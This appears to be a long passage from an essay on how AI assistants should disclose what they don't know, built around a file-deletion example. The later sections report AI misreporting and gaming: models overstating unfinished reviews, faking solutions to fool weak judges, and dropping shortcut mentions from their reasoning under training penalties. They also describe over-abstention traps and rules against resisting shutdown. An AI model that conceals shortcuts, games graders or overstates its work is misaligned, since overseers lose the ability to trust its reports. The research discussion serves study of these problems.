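A duty to disclose would be unnecessary if the better-informed party had its own reason to raise every overlooked possibility. Francetich and Schipper examine this with a buyer who hires a contractor but can't imagine all the costs the contractor might face, such as a government ordering a new weapon system or an economics professor having a house remodelled. Before the buyer offers any contracts, the contractor may point out possibilities the buyer has missed.

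If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, contractors who face those costs always have an incentive to tell the buyer, because otherwise none of the contracts on offer would be worth taking. With three possible levels of cost, the two cheaper types of contractor also want the buyer to know about the most expensive type, because they look better by comparison. This may not hold with more than three levels. If the buyer has overlooked only low costs, no contractor mentions them, because even the cheapest prefers a buyer who thinks the job has to be expensive.

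Francetich and Schipper also describe a model by Filiz-Ozbay in which an insurer has an incentive to leave out of a contract some contingencies that the customer hasn't thought of.

An AI assistant doesn't earn a contractor's profit, so these results don't apply to it directly. But if its training rewarded completed tasks and satisfied users, it may have learned to act as if it wanted approval. It might then readily point out overlooked problems with keeping the files, such as a privacy law that requires the company to erase old records, but be slower to mention ones with deleting them. A disclosure rule matters most where the assistant has something to gain from staying silent.

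### The cost of speaking

A disclosure is worth making if

q × G > c,

where q is the chance that it changes the principal's decision, G is the average gain when it does, and c is the cost of making and reading it. If one disclosure in 50 leads the manager to archive valuable files instead of deleting them, for a gain of $5,600 each time, the average disclosure is worth $112. Reading a sentence costs a dollar or two of the manager's time. For a folder of duplicate party photographs, the same sentence may not be worth reading.

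The manager's attention is also limited, so each disclosure makes the others less likely to have an effect. Suppose the assistant takes 200 actions a week and one of them is the risky deletion. If it attaches a warning to every action and the manager reads one warning in 20, the important one has a 5% chance of being read and an expected value of $280. If the assistant warns only about the ten most doubtful actions and the manager reads all ten, the same warning is worth the full $5,600. Zhong and colleagues report that some users let agents proceed without asking, apparently because of the number of requests, which suggests that this danger is real.

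Reading disclosures takes the user's attention, so an assistant should leave out minor doubts and combine repeated ones. If 60 folders depend on the same untested backup, one sentence can cover them all. When an action is trivial, the assistant may not need to disclose its doubts at all.

Some people will suspect that disclosure mainly protects the AI system or its developer, and they are right about general disclaimers. A general disclaimer takes almost no effort to write, gives the manager nothing to act on, and lets the developer blame the manager after a disaster for approving the deletion in spite of it. A more specific admission, such as "I have not tested the backups", helps the manager decide what to do next. It also leaves the assistant open to criticism if the test would have taken two minutes.

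So disclosure shouldn't replace an easy check, such as looking up a fee in a price list. This objection affects what the assistant should write and when it should do more work, but the assistant still has a duty to disclose gaps that remain after the easy checks.

### Caution as an alternative

The assistant could avoid the problem by choosing a safer action without bothering the manager. AI researchers have proposed systems that do something like this.

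In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot whose designer wrote its goals with only certain surroundings in mind. For example, the designer wants the robot to prefer dirt paths to grass and never thinks about lava. The robot treats the written goals as evidence of what the designer wanted in those surroundings. That evidence doesn't cover lava, so the robot remains uncertain whether lava is harmless or terrible. If it is also averse to risk, it goes around the lava. Similarly, if a manager tells an assistant to delete unused files but seems to have been thinking of old marketing folders, the assistant could leave the finance archive alone.

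*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that selects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passes a threshold. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among those models. Suppose the storage assistant has two models, one in which the backups work (98%) and one in which they don't exist (2%). With a 95% threshold, it selects only the first and deletes the files. With a 99% threshold, it selects both. Deletion then has a worst-case expected loss of $295,000, while archiving gains $4,500 in either case, so the assistant archives the files.

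Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent with a rich enough set of models will, with high probability, not cause an event of a kind that has never happened before, even if its designers can't say which events they fear. The agent can hand a decision to a human mentor. Over time it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. The result is theoretical and concerns an idealised agent, so a company could not simply install the method in an office assistant.

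In the storage example, silent caution leads to the right action, but it may still hurt the manager. Archiving costs $500, and the manager might have settled the assistant's doubt about the backups with one sentence, such as "IT restored some of those files yesterday". More importantly, if the backups don't work, an assistant that archives the files and says nothing leaves the manager believing that they do, and the company could permanently lose important files the next time somebody deletes something.

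The cautious choice isn't always obvious either. Keeping the archive is safer if a court has ordered the company to preserve its records, but riskier if a privacy law requires it to erase them. Asking a human mentor to decide doesn't help if the mentor also assumes that the backups work. And if the assistant skips 20 folders out of caution but reports that the clean-up is finished, it overstates what it has done.

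An AI assistant can act cautiously without disclosing its doubts first if the safer action is nearly free and within the agreed scope. For example, it can move an unimportant folder to the recycle bin and mention its doubts afterwards. When caution costs the principal real money, or when the doubt concerns something the principal would want to fix, the assistant should disclose the doubt as well as being careful.

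### What developers ask of their models

The large AI developers have begun to publish rules for their models' behaviour. These rules deal more directly with honesty about confidence and unfinished work, and with care over side effects, than with a model's ignorance of consequences.

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI lists "expressing uncertainty" and "providing users with the information they need to make their own informed decisions" among the ways to reduce harm from a model's mistakes. If the assistant can't fulfil an instruction, it "should be explicit about this". OpenAI also tells the assistant to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to avoid "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" that the user may not have intended to allow. It recommends backups and trial runs before any step that the assistant can't reverse.

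One of OpenAI's examples resembles the storage case. A user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the approved response, the assistant warns that these steps could be hard to undo if it makes a mistake, and offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them.

The assistant in this example discloses a known risk, that a mistake could be hard to undo. It does not tell the user which emails it hasn't checked or which effects it can't predict, and OpenAI's section on side effects does not require it to. In that section and the one on scope, OpenAI mainly discusses uncertainty about what the user wants. A good scope, for instance, should settle "the most consequential uncertainties about the user's goals and values". But an assistant could know exactly what the manager wants and still be wrong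 about the backups. OpenAI's advice to back up files before irreversible steps would protect the finance archive, but the manager might never learn why the backup was necessary.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company later added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Spec, on August 18, 2026. Clarity about general limits would help, but it isn't the same as disclosing a gap in a particular forecast. An assistant can say that it never sees files on employees' laptops without mentioning that this deletion depends on one of those laptops holding the only other copy.

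Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, to be honest about what it did and didn't do, and not to pass off deliberately weakened work as its best. Anthropic also asks for special caution with destructive actions, on the grounds that pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before such an action. Anthropic comes closest to addressing ignorance of consequences in a passage on humility, where it describes Claude as acting in a large and complex world that it will often fail to understand, and asks it to act with care and restraint. Together with the rules on honesty and confirmation, this passage gives Claude good reason to disclose a doubt about the backups, but Claude has to use its own judgement to make that connection.

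Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 puts more emphasis on control. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft aims to keep humans in meaningful control and will guide model development from 2027 on. According to Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026), the draft bars Microsoft's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

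A ban on hidden reasoning would apply to an assistant that doubted the backups and concealed the doubt. It would do less about an assistant that never considered the backups, since that assistant would have no reasoning to hide. Even if the reasoning is open, the manager may miss the one doubt that matters among several pages of text.

All these documents describe how developers want their models to behave, which may differ from how the models actually behave. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. In the OverclaimBench tests described earlier, models from OpenAI and Anthropic often misled users about incomplete reviews, although both companies had published rules on honesty about unfinished work.

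## What a useful statement of ignorance contains

An assistant that writes "There may be unforeseen effects" just before it deletes the folder is being honest. But the warning applies to every deletion and also to keeping the folder, so it doesn't help the manager choose between the two.

### Four tests

A useful disclosure passes four tests:

1. It differs from one action to another.
2. It names the gap or the assumption.
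3. It explains what would close the gap, and at what cost.
4. Somebody could later find it wrong.

The manager can check whether a sentence is specific to the proposed action by imagining it in a request to delete something else. "There may be unforeseen effects" applies equally to the finance archive and a folder of party photographs, while "I have not asked the accountants whether they use this folder" is relevant only to the archive.

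Naming the gap helps the manager decide what to do next. According to *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, people who know where an expert's uncertainty comes from can protect themselves against it, order the analysis that would reduce it, or design a better action. If the doubt is about the backups, the manager should call IT, and if it is about who uses the folder, the manager should call finance. "I am not fully confident" doesn't help the manager choose between them. A specific statement need not be long or technical. The article's example begins, "We have little experience with the effects of current ocean acidification", which a reader can understand without knowing any chemistry.

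The manager also needs to know how much work a check would take, since a doubt too small to justify half a day of an engineer's time may still justify an email. If nothing would resolve the uncertainty before the action, the assistant should say so and look for a reversible step instead.

The last test excludes statements that protect their writer because nothing could show them to be false, such as "My analysis may be incomplete." "I searched 90 days of access logs" passes, because the session record could show a search of only 30. The statement must also describe the event precisely. Issues in Science and Technology gives the example of rain forecasts. People have a feeling for what 70% means, but many don't know whether it refers to the share of the day, the share of the area or the chance of measurable rain at the weather station. "Nobody uses this folder" is similarly ambiguous. It could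 mean that nobody opened the folder in the past 90 days, which the assistant can support, or that no person or program depends on it, which the assistant can't.

The four tests apply only to gaps that could change the manager's decision, because a statement about any other gap can pass all four and still be useless. For example, "I have not checked the folder's name for spelling mistakes" is specific and easy to prove wrong, and the gap is easy to fix.

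### When a bare warning is the right one

When an assistant has good reason to expect surprises but can't name a particular gap in its forecast, the honest statement is a general one. If its developer required it to name a specific gap every time, it might invent one or leave the warning out. A list of three well-described gaps can also give the impression that there are no others.

A general warning can be informative if the assistant doesn't attach it to everything. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 folders have a problem that nobody has thought of. If the assistant warns about all 1,000, the chance that a given folder has such a problem is 10% both before and after the manager reads the warning. Now suppose it warns only about folders that seem unusual, for instance because several departments share them, and that this covers 60 of the 100 problem folders and 90 of the other 900. A folder with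 a warning then has a 40% chance of a problem (60/150), and a folder without one has about a 4.7% chance (40/850).

In general, if p is the share of folders with a problem, h the share of those that get a warning, and f the share of the other folders that get one, the chance of a problem given a warning is

ph / (ph + (1 − p)f).

When h and f are equal, this equals p, and the warning adds no information. The wording is the same in both cases, so the warning is informative only if the assistant is selective about when to give it.

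The manager can't work out h and f from a single message. The company could estimate them only from a record of past warnings and problems. Without that record, the manager can judge the warning only by the reason the assistant gives for it, for example that the company is cleaning up finance files for the first time.

### Unforeseeable risks in research consent

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they give people a new drug. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out the Common Rule, the US rules for research on human subjects. Its section on informed consent, 45 CFR 46.116, requires investigators to describe any "reasonably foreseeable risks". When appropriate, they must also state that the treatment or procedure may involve risks that are "currently unforeseeable", and promise to pass on significant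 new findings that might affect a person's willingness to continue. The rules also forbid any wording by which people appear to give up their legal rights or release the investigators from liability for negligence, so investigators can't use an admission of ignorance to escape that liability.

The FDA has a parallel rule for the trials it regulates. Its nonbinding guidance says the statement is appropriate when an ethics board judges that the information is material to a person's decision to take part. The guidance also goes further than the rule. If long-term safety studies are unfinished, it recommends that researchers explain that they have not completed studies that might identify risks such as cancer or birth defects, and that the drug may therefore have risks they can't foresee. This version passes more of the tests than the bare statement because it names the missing studies, would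 be false for a drug that had been through them, and implies that completing them would provide the missing information.

General statements that unknown risks exist are very common. Horng, Emanuel and colleagues (2002), in *Descriptions of benefits and risks in consent forms*, examined 272 forms from phase 1 cancer trials, which test a drug's safety and dose before anyone tests whether it works. Of these, 229 (84%) stated that there were unknown risks, and 224 indicated that severe or permanent harm was possible. Koyfman, McCabe and colleagues (2009), in *A Consent Form Template for Phase I Oncology Trials*, later offered a shorter standard form, with a table listing each known side effect, its likelihood, when it starts and whether it is reversible. The form also includes fixed wording that unknown side effects could occur. A sentence that appears in nearly every form can't help a patient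 choose between two phase 1 trials, but it may help the patient see how such a trial differs from treatment with a familiar drug.

Much less is known about whether people understand these statements. In *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, a meta-analysis, participants generally knew that a trial carried risks but were less likely to be able to name one.

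More relevant evidence comes from a study of first-in-human trials, in which nobody has taken the drug before. In *Improving oncology first-in-human and Window of opportunity informed consent forms*, Avinger, Sibold and colleagues (2023) analysed 20 consent forms at one cancer centre and interviewed 17 patients who had joined such trials. Nineteen of the forms disclosed that the drug was untested in humans, yet only 10 of the 17 patients understood that they were in a first-in-human trial. Only five forms said so in the section on the study's purpose, where 14 of the patients wanted it. The sample is small, and the researchers did not test whether moving the sentence would improve understanding. The result is still discouraging, because "nobody has taken this drug before" is far more concrete than "there may be unforeseeable risks".

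When a statement doesn't mention what is unknown, people may fill the gap with their own assumptions. For *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials*, Fisher, Monahan and Walker (2019) interviewed 178 paid healthy volunteers in drug trials. Consent forms generally don't cover speculative long-term risks, so the volunteers supplied their own theories. One man wondered if he would have Parkinson's disease in 45 years because of the trial. A woman who had been in seven trials was sure that one pill could do no lasting harm. Some volunteers treated higher pay as a sign of higher risk, and many assumed that more milligrams always meant more danger, although some drugs are dangerous at tiny doses. None of those who denied long-term risks gave their absence from the form as a reason. An office manager who hears nothing about backups may likewise rely on an assumption about how companies usually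 work.

### A place for unknowns in an agent's design

Developers can also build an agent so that it has to record what it doesn't know, instead of hoping that it will mention the gaps in its prose. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, published in October, describe an agent that stores its beliefs about its surroundings as hypotheses of the form

C and A ⇒ Y,

meaning that when condition C holds and the agent takes action A, it should observe result Y. The agent forms new hypotheses after a failed prediction or when it meets a "decision-critical unknown", one whose answer would change what it should do next. It may run an experiment only if the result could change a decision, no established rule already answers the question, and it can actually set the experiment up. Before the experiment begins, it fixes what would count for the hypothesis and what would count against it.

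The storage assistant could write its belief about the backups as a test: if the nightly backup includes the folder (C) and IT restores a file from it (A), the file will open with the right contents (Y). Wang and colleagues treat a test as inconclusive, rather than as a success or failure, if the required condition did not demonstrably hold or the result was missing or ambiguous. If the assistant deletes the folder and nobody asks for a file back for a month, nobody has tried the backups, so the month without requests is not evidence that they work.

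In ALFWorld, a text-based household game, the agent succeeded in 66.4% of tasks using Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 42.5% for a version that could not use the rules it learned. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 76.1% and 44.8%. These comparisons cover the whole system, so they don't isolate the value of recording unknowns. They also measure how well the agent played, but a disclosure has to help a person decide. The agent runs its experiments in the live environment, which doesn't help when the action is a permanent deletion.

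*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, October 2026) focuses on the people who have to answer for an agent's actions. Dykstra, a security researcher, argues that nobody will ever fully understand such systems, so organisations should make their partial understanding accountable. That requires a bounded scope with explicit assumptions, evidence that people can inspect, a responsible person, visible residual unknowns, information that people can act on, and upkeep as the system changes. One of the tools Dykstra proposes is a register of residual unknowns.

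Two of these conditions, a responsible person and upkeep, add to the four tests. "Nobody has tested the backups" may be clear to five people who each expect one of the others to test them. A register could name the IT manager as the person who has to arrange a test or accept the risk. Upkeep matters because a disclosure can go out of date. If IT tests the backups in March and moves them to another provider in May, the assistant should stop treating them as tested. The Common Rule's provision for passing on new findings serves a similar purpose.

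Dykstra also argues that an assistant needs such a device more than a human colleague does. People admit that they don't know, ask for help when they are unsure, and hedge in ways their colleagues learn to read, but current AI systems write almost as fluently when they have no sound basis for what they say. Dykstra's three examples, which include a coding agent and an update to an insulin-delivery system, illustrate how the proposal would work but can't show that it would improve people's decisions.

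If the field is compulsory, an agent will enter a critical unknown in every request, even when it has found none, and the entries may become as uniform as the sentence in the consent forms. The field should therefore accept "none found", followed by where the agent looked. The company could then compare the entries with the session log, as described earlier for lists of unchecked files.

### How readers react to admitted ignorance

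People who give advice often fear that their audience will trust them less if they admit ignorance. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this with 1,122 people. Each read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people. A third saw the estimate with a vague caveat that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the average ratings of uncertainty and trust, with higher numbers meaning more of each.

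| What readers saw | Perceived uncertainty of the number | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague caveat | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made readers see the number as less certain without significantly reducing their trust in it or its source. The vague caveat reduced trust in both, although the loss of trust in the source did not recur in a second experiment.

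That second experiment also varied the size of the uncertainty. Some readers learned that the unemployment figure could be "slightly" higher or lower, others "somewhat" or "a lot". Other groups saw narrower or wider ranges. The size had no clear effect on how uncertain readers thought the number was, and only a small effect on their trust. Readers seem to have reacted mainly to whether there was a caveat and what form it took. A vague warning from an assistant may therefore reduce trust without conveying how serious the doubt is.

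van der Bles and colleagues did not test a caveat that named a gap in words, such as "the survey left out people without a fixed address". Their result is a good reason to avoid vague warnings, but it can't show that a specific verbal warning would do as well as a range.

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of describing the quality of evidence, rather than the uncertainty in a number, in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*. They showed Americans a graphic giving the chance of COVID-19 infection or transmission as 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it. In the second of two experiments, with 1,191 people, different versions labelled the quality of the evidence "high", labelled it "low" or did not mention it. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the information was 4.68 with the "high" label, 4.48 with no label and 4.07 with the "low" label. Ratings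 of how well eye protection works followed the same order, at 4.65, 4.45 and 4.11, although everyone had seen the same percentages.

Responses to evidence labelled "low" differed significantly from responses to evidence labelled "high" and to unlabelled evidence, which did not differ significantly from each other. People therefore responded to unlabelled evidence much as they did to strong evidence. Schneider and colleagues suggest that readers may assume a clearly presented figure has good evidence behind it, or that they may start from a neutral view and react more strongly to bad news than to good. On either explanation, an assistant that doesn't disclose that its evidence is weak gets more trust than that evidence justifies.

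If the evidence really is weak, the drop in trust is the label's intended effect, though it is sometimes presented as a drawback of candour. The label's effect on what people planned to do is uncertain. In the first experiment, with 949 people, those who saw "low" were less willing to wear eye protection than those who saw "high" (3.47 against 3.85). In the second, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. A label on its own gives readers little to do except follow the advice or ignore it, whereas a manager who learns which check is missing can also order that check.

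Some readers think less of a person who admits uncertainty. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which officials gave a range for an environmental health risk. Between 25% and 49% of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A developer that measures success by immediate user ratings would notice the smaller group.

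All these people were judging unfamiliar reports on public questions. The office manager deals with the same assistant every week, can ask it questions, and will eventually learn whether its warnings were worth reading, so the effects may differ considerably in size. Specific statements probably still help more, since Xu and colleagues found that evidence helped readers of coding agents' reports but a bare mention did not.

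### A poor disclosure and a good one

Here is a poor disclosure for the storage case:

> I have reviewed the folder and it appears to be unused. Deleting it should lower your storage costs. My analysis may be incomplete, and there may be unforeseen effects. Shall I proceed?

"Reviewed" could mean anything from reading every file to reading only the folder's name. The warning could apply to any folder, and the manager doesn't know whom to ask.

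A better version covers all four kinds of limit in fewer than 120 words:

> Deleting this finance folder would save about $300. I am assuming the nightly backup includes it, but I have not restored a file to check, which IT could do in 20 minutes. I found no reads in 90 days of logs, but that could miss a yearly job, and I have not sent finance an email to ask. I cannot predict whether staff will start keeping private copies. Last year's complaints give evidence both ways, and hiding the folder for a month would tell us more. This is our first finance clean-up, so unexpected effects are more likely than usual, and I have not asked department heads what could go wrong. I suggest hiding the folder until IT and finance reply.

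The opening line gives the benefit, so the manager can weigh everything below it against $300. It also shows that the folder is a finance folder, which may be enough to make a busy manager read on.

The assumption about the backup comes next because the company would need the backup to undo any other mistake. The assistant doesn't give a probability, since it has no record of past restores to base one on.

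In the line on what it has not checked, the assistant reports the log search and what that search cannot detect. It lists finance separately because asking the accountants is a different check.

The prediction line is confined to one reaction, and the assistant mentions the complaints to show that it tried to make a forecast.

The line on other effects repeats the bare warning but adds a reason. It names no consequence because the assistant has none in mind, but it would be out of place in the tenth clean-up of marketing folders, and the manager can check whether this is the first clean-up for finance. The assistant also admits that nobody has asked the department heads, which is a gap in the search, and asking them could reveal the court order.

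The manager can approve the suggestion at the end with one word. Hiding the folder is easy to reverse and starts the trial at once, and the only drawback is that the saving comes slightly later. The manager may still prefer to delete the folder immediately, perhaps because IT restored a file from it yesterday.

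## Whether the system's account of its limits can be trusted

Even a specific disclosure helps the office manager only if it is true. An assistant that says "I have not asked finance" may be reporting honestly. But it may have learned in training to pass off guesses as findings because admitting ignorance is penalized, or to claim ignorance to avoid trouble.

### Experts who want to look competent

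Human experts have similar reasons to guess. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) models experts who advise politicians on policies whose effects are sometimes impossible to know. Experts who care about their reputation for competence may not want to admit ignorance. Backus and Little find that checking whether anybody could have known the answer can help, while checking whether the experts' predictions came true does little by itself.

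A simplified example shows why. Suppose a company asks consultants yes-or-no questions, such as whether the staff will object to a clean-up. Half the consultants are competent, and 40% of the questions are answerable. A competent consultant finds the answers to these questions and recognises that the rest are unanswerable. An incompetent one can't tell which questions are answerable and has an even chance of guessing right. Each consultant wants only to look competent.

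If the company checks only whether answers are right, a consultant who says "I don't know" shows that they lack the answer. Competent consultants lack it 60% of the time and incompetent ones always do, so the company's estimate of the chance that the consultant is competent falls from 50% to 37.5% (0.3/0.8). A wrong answer lowers the estimate by the same amount, provided that both types guess equally often when they lack the answer, as their identical incentives suggest. A right answer raises it. Guessing therefore never hurts a consultant's reputation more than saying "I don't know" and may improve it, so every consultant who lacks the answer guesses.

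If the company checks only whether each question was answerable, a competent consultant no longer guesses at an unanswerable question, because only an incompetent one would answer it. Incompetent consultants still have some reason to gamble that the question is answerable, but in this example four out of five of them admit that they don't know. If the company checks both the question and the answer, all of them admit it.

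The argument holds only if competent experts can recognise an unanswerable question, somebody can later establish whether it was one, and experts care about their reputation. A language model has no career to protect, but training can create a similar pressure if it rewards answers that look competent.

Unlike the consultants' employer, a developer can decide directly how much to reward an admission of ignorance. The developer can also write training questions whose answers are missing from the material provided, but it is much harder to establish whether a better forecaster could have predicted how one company's staff would react. A model might also learn to admit ignorance only on questions that resemble the developer's unanswerable ones.

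### Scores that reward guessing

Many tests of language models check only whether an answer is right. A guess has some chance of earning points and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing maximizes a model's expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring is an important reason why models still state falsehoods confidently after training meant to prevent it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. On SWE-bench, for instance, an agent that admits it can't repair a program gets the same zero as one that submits a broken repair. A version of this work appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

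Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if c is greater than t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty as 2, but its formula yields 3.) At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70% confidence, it is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points, so the model should respond "I don't know".

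The penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each answer the same 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. Under ordinary scoring, the second model wins by 70 points to 60. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it loses 90 points for its 30 errors and ends up with −20, while the first still has 60.

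The best threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. In the earlier example, deleting a folder saved $300, but rebuilding it would cost $2,000 if somebody needed it. A mistaken deletion would therefore leave the company $1,700 worse off, about 5.67 times the gain from a correct one. That ratio corresponds to t = 0.85, so deletion is worthwhile only if the assistant is more than 85% sure that nobody needs the folder. Because the harm varies between uses, Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions. Testers could then change it and check whether the model's answer and error rates change accordingly.

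### What training for abstention has achieved

Changing the reward changes how models behave. In *TruthRL* (2025), rewarding only right answers quickly reduced abstention to almost nothing, while a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error kept it at a meaningful level. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

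Penalties can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" in a common form of training that compares several attempts at the same question. Early on, many sets of attempts contain only errors and abstentions, so abstaining looks better, and the model may learn to abstain before it has found any right answers. Once every attempt is an abstention, the model has no differences between attempts to learn from.

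Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model may stay stuck refusing to answer. If it answers with probability s, the training signal that could make it answer more often is proportional to s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The same factor weakens the term that training usually includes to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero because a model that refuses everything loses no points, and this looks like progress to the developer. In experiments, within ten training steps the penalty had stopped language models from answering questions they could still solve.

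As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose that the model always answer and always state its confidence. Training rewards correct answers and, separately, accurate confidence, using a measure such as the Brier score. The user then sets a confidence threshold and ignores answers that fall below it. In their experiments, this approach raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered. It also suits the storage case, because the manager gets a forecast and can decide how much confidence to require.

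Most earlier methods train a model for a single error penalty, so a developer generally has to retrain it to use a different one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method that trains a model to follow any confidence target stated in the request, with competitive calibration. But a model can abstain more often without following the target. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests whether open models follow it by varying the stated threshold and including a rule that forbids abstaining.

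This research mostly uses questions whose answers a program can check. "I don't know" is enough for those questions, but a manager also needs to learn which assumption is doubtful and who could test it. Without special training, a model's tone is little help in judging whether its answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge.

### Confessions

OpenAI has tried a different approach, which rewards a model for admitting what it did wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure, which the company tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

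1. The model answers the user and earns the usual reward, which depends on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.
2. A new message asks it for a confession. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, judging whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered.
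4. That score affects only the training of the confession. It neither raises nor lowers the reward for the main answer.

A model that cheated on a programming test can keep its reward for passing and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. Because this is the probability of both happening, the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

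In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both answers and confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the judge became worse at noticing broken instructions in the answers, but the confessions became more honest. Eventually the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the instructions.

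Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, suggest that the model learned to confess honestly because honesty was easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so faking earns more reward on average. When the same model writes its confession, it may again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge, but an honest account is now easy to produce because the model can point to the trick it used. If the judge accepts honest accounts more than half the time, honesty earns more reward.

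This argument is weaker for subtle problems. Suppose the judge would notice a concealed problem only 1% of the time, but would misunderstand an honest explanation of it and mark it down 5% of the time. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model gets more reward on average by concealing the problem. The model could still look candid by confessing to a few minor faults. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, done with relatively little computation and data.

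When confessions failed, the model was almost always genuinely confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. That is an encouraging sign of the model's honesty, but it also shows that a system can confess only what it recognises. In the storage case, the assistant might confess that it called the backups reliable without testing them, but it could not disclose the risk of a lawsuit it had never thought of. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions may miss such unknown unknowns, because a model may answer honestly only the questions that people know to ask.

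A confession also comes after the answer, which would be too late to prevent a permanent deletion. A developer could ask for a confession about the proposed plan before the assistant acts, but OpenAI's published tests concern finished answers.

Some models also confess to things they don't do. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct claimed four traits that nobody had trained it to have, including inventing citations, in 17.5% to 20% of answers to relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in 0% to 2.5%. Fluent self-criticism isn't good evidence of self-knowledge. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing which text a teenager had written, then told them the answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 named stereotyping as its mistake most often, yet the bias affected it most. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026),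 models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well. An assistant's claim that it tends to overlook legal risks may likewise describe language models in general.

### When a penalty reaches the admission

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can also contain admissions. Barak and colleagues think it may reveal problems that a confession misses, because it doesn't follow a fixed list of questions. But the reasoning is useful only if training hasn't taught the model to leave things out.

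Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which this seems to have happened. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. In this small run, which did not contribute to any released model, a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without properly doing the task) also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

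A single small run could be unusual, and the number of shortcuts might have risen anyway. But in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google takes this as evidence that the penalty caused the decline in openness.

OpenAI's method avoids this by keeping the two rewards separate. Separating them is harder when the disclosure comes before an action, because the disclosure is meant to influence what happens next. If the assistant mentions the untested backups, the manager may refuse the deletion, and a developer that rewards completed deletions would then penalise the disclosure. It would be better to reward the assistant for giving the manager the information they need to make a good decision, even if they decide against the deletion.

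### Feigned and cultivated ignorance

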